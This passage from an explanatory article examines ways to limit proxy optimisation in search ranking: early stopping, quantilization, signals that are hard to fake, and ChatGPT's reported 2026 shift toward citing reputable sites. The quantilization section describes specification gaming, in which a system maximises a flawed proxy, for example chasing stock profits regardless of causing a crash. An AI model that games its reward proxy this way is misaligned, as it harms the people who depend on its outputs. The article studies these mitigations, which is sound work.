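The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem, because it stops optimizing the proxy as soon as a fall is possible.

The rule also needs an upper limit for $\theta$. If developers underestimate $\theta$, training may go too far, and in the worst case the rule gives no protection. Search developers could apply the same idea more simply by having people grade a sample of results while a ranker trains on clicks, and stopping training when the grades no longer improve. This would take far less work than grading every page, but the sample has to include the kinds of query on which the proxy fails.

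### Choosing at random among the best

Quantilization limits selection by ranking a system's options by the proxy, then picking one at random from the top fraction $q$. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal with the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

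The next table shows what this gives up, using the same 100 pages and an error of 1. It also includes a second case, in which one of the 100 pages is a fake that always gets the highest score. The fake has a relevance of −10 to represent a harmful answer.

| Rule | Expected relevance, no fake | Expected relevance, one fake |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 1.77 | −10.00 |
| Pick at random from the top 10 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
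| Pick at random from the top 20 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Pick at random from the top 50 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Choosing from the top 10 pages loses about 31 percent of the relevance when there is no fake page, but avoids the harmful page nine times in ten when there is one. Choosing from more pages gives more protection but also includes more mediocre pages, so the top 20 does better here than the top 10 or the top 50.

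Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains the limits of the protection that quantilization offers. A system that chooses from the top fraction $q$ of options picks any option at most $1/q$ times as often as a random choice would, so bad options that are rare to begin with stay fairly rare. This guarantee holds even if the proxy greatly overrates some options, but only if there is a limit to how much it can underrate them.

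On the web, bad options may not stay rare, because publishers can add more of them. If ten fakes had the highest scores, an engine that picks at random from the top ten would always pick a fake. Quantilization is therefore better suited to accidental errors than to an organised attack.

Carey also tested quantilization in three modified computer games, using recorded human play as the set of options. In all three, it beat systems trained to maximise the proxy. It did somewhat worse than imitating the human players in two games, and in the third it did clearly better only when it used the top 1 percent of recordings. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that for systems that generate their own options, quantilization adds little to the underlying model for the computing power it needs. A search engine has already scored its candidates, so it would need little extra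 computing, but users would get different pages each time they asked the same question.

### Signals that are hard to fake

None of these methods stops publishers from adapting. A signal is hard to fake when it takes more effort to produce for a bad page than for a good one, and adding a recent date takes almost no effort for either. Original measurements of a product take more work, but a publisher can invent the numbers, so a search engine would need some way to check them.

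An engine can make freshness harder to fake by comparing a page with an earlier stored copy instead of relying on the stated date. If a guide has a new date but the same text, the engine can keep the old date. This catches pages where only the date has changed, but the amount of new text is also a proxy. Replacing a chief executive's name changes two words and may be the most important update on the page. A language model can also reword the whole guide without adding any information. Comparing the facts in the two versions would be more accurate, but it takes more computing and can introduce errors.

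Keeping the ranking formula secret, as Google does in part, can delay publishers' efforts to adapt to it, but they can still edit a page and see whether its ranking changes. Secrecy also makes independent tests harder and leaves honest publishers to act on rumours, as CNET seems to have done.

### ChatGPT's move toward reputable sites

Building a website's reputation takes longer than adding a new date to a page, and ChatGPT seems to have started relying more on reputation in 2026. Ahrefs compared 2.4 million US answers from March with 3.8 million from September, according to Search Engine Journal. PubMed, the US government's database of medical research, rose from 64th to fourth among the most-cited sites, while WebMD, which summarises such research for the public, fell from 18th to 79th. The share of answers citing Reddit fell from 19.1 to 2.3 percent, and the share citing Wikipedia from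 14.1 to 2.9 percent.

Ahrefs had added new questions between March and September, which alone could have changed the ranking. So it checked about 25,000 questions that appeared in both months, and every site in its chart moved in the same direction. Another company, Promptwatch, also found a sharp fall in Reddit's share of citations by mid-August.

ChatGPT can limit a search to one website with the command "site:". Peec AI found that the share of searches using it rose from about 0.3 to 23 percent when ChatGPT 5.6 became the default, according to another Search Engine Journal article. Ahrefs found a share of 6.8 percent among logged-out users of the free version, and the consultancy Nectiv found 64 percent through OpenAI's API. The companies studied different models and questions, so these figures don't give one overall rate.

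The article's author infers that OpenAI is trying to keep spam out of its answers. This fits the decline of lists, how-to guides and comparison pages, the formats publishers have used most heavily for GEO spam. But OpenAI could equally want more accurate answers about medicine and prices, whether or not spam was the problem.

Reputation is another proxy. PubMed lists small and preliminary studies alongside strong ones. Someone asking whether a drug is safe may learn more from a careful summary of twenty trials than from the abstract of one. A manufacturer's website is the best source for a product's price but a poor one for its faults. Of ChatGPT's searches restricted to the 160 or so most-searched websites, 75.9 percent went to companies' own sites. A new website with excellent reviews has no reputation yet, just as a new page has no links.

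Nobody graded the answers in these comparisons, so the citation counts can't show whether the answers improved. Swapping the website names on two texts would also miss much of the effect, because a search restricted to one site excludes all the others before the model reads anything. A better test would run the same questions with and without the restriction and have people grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which.
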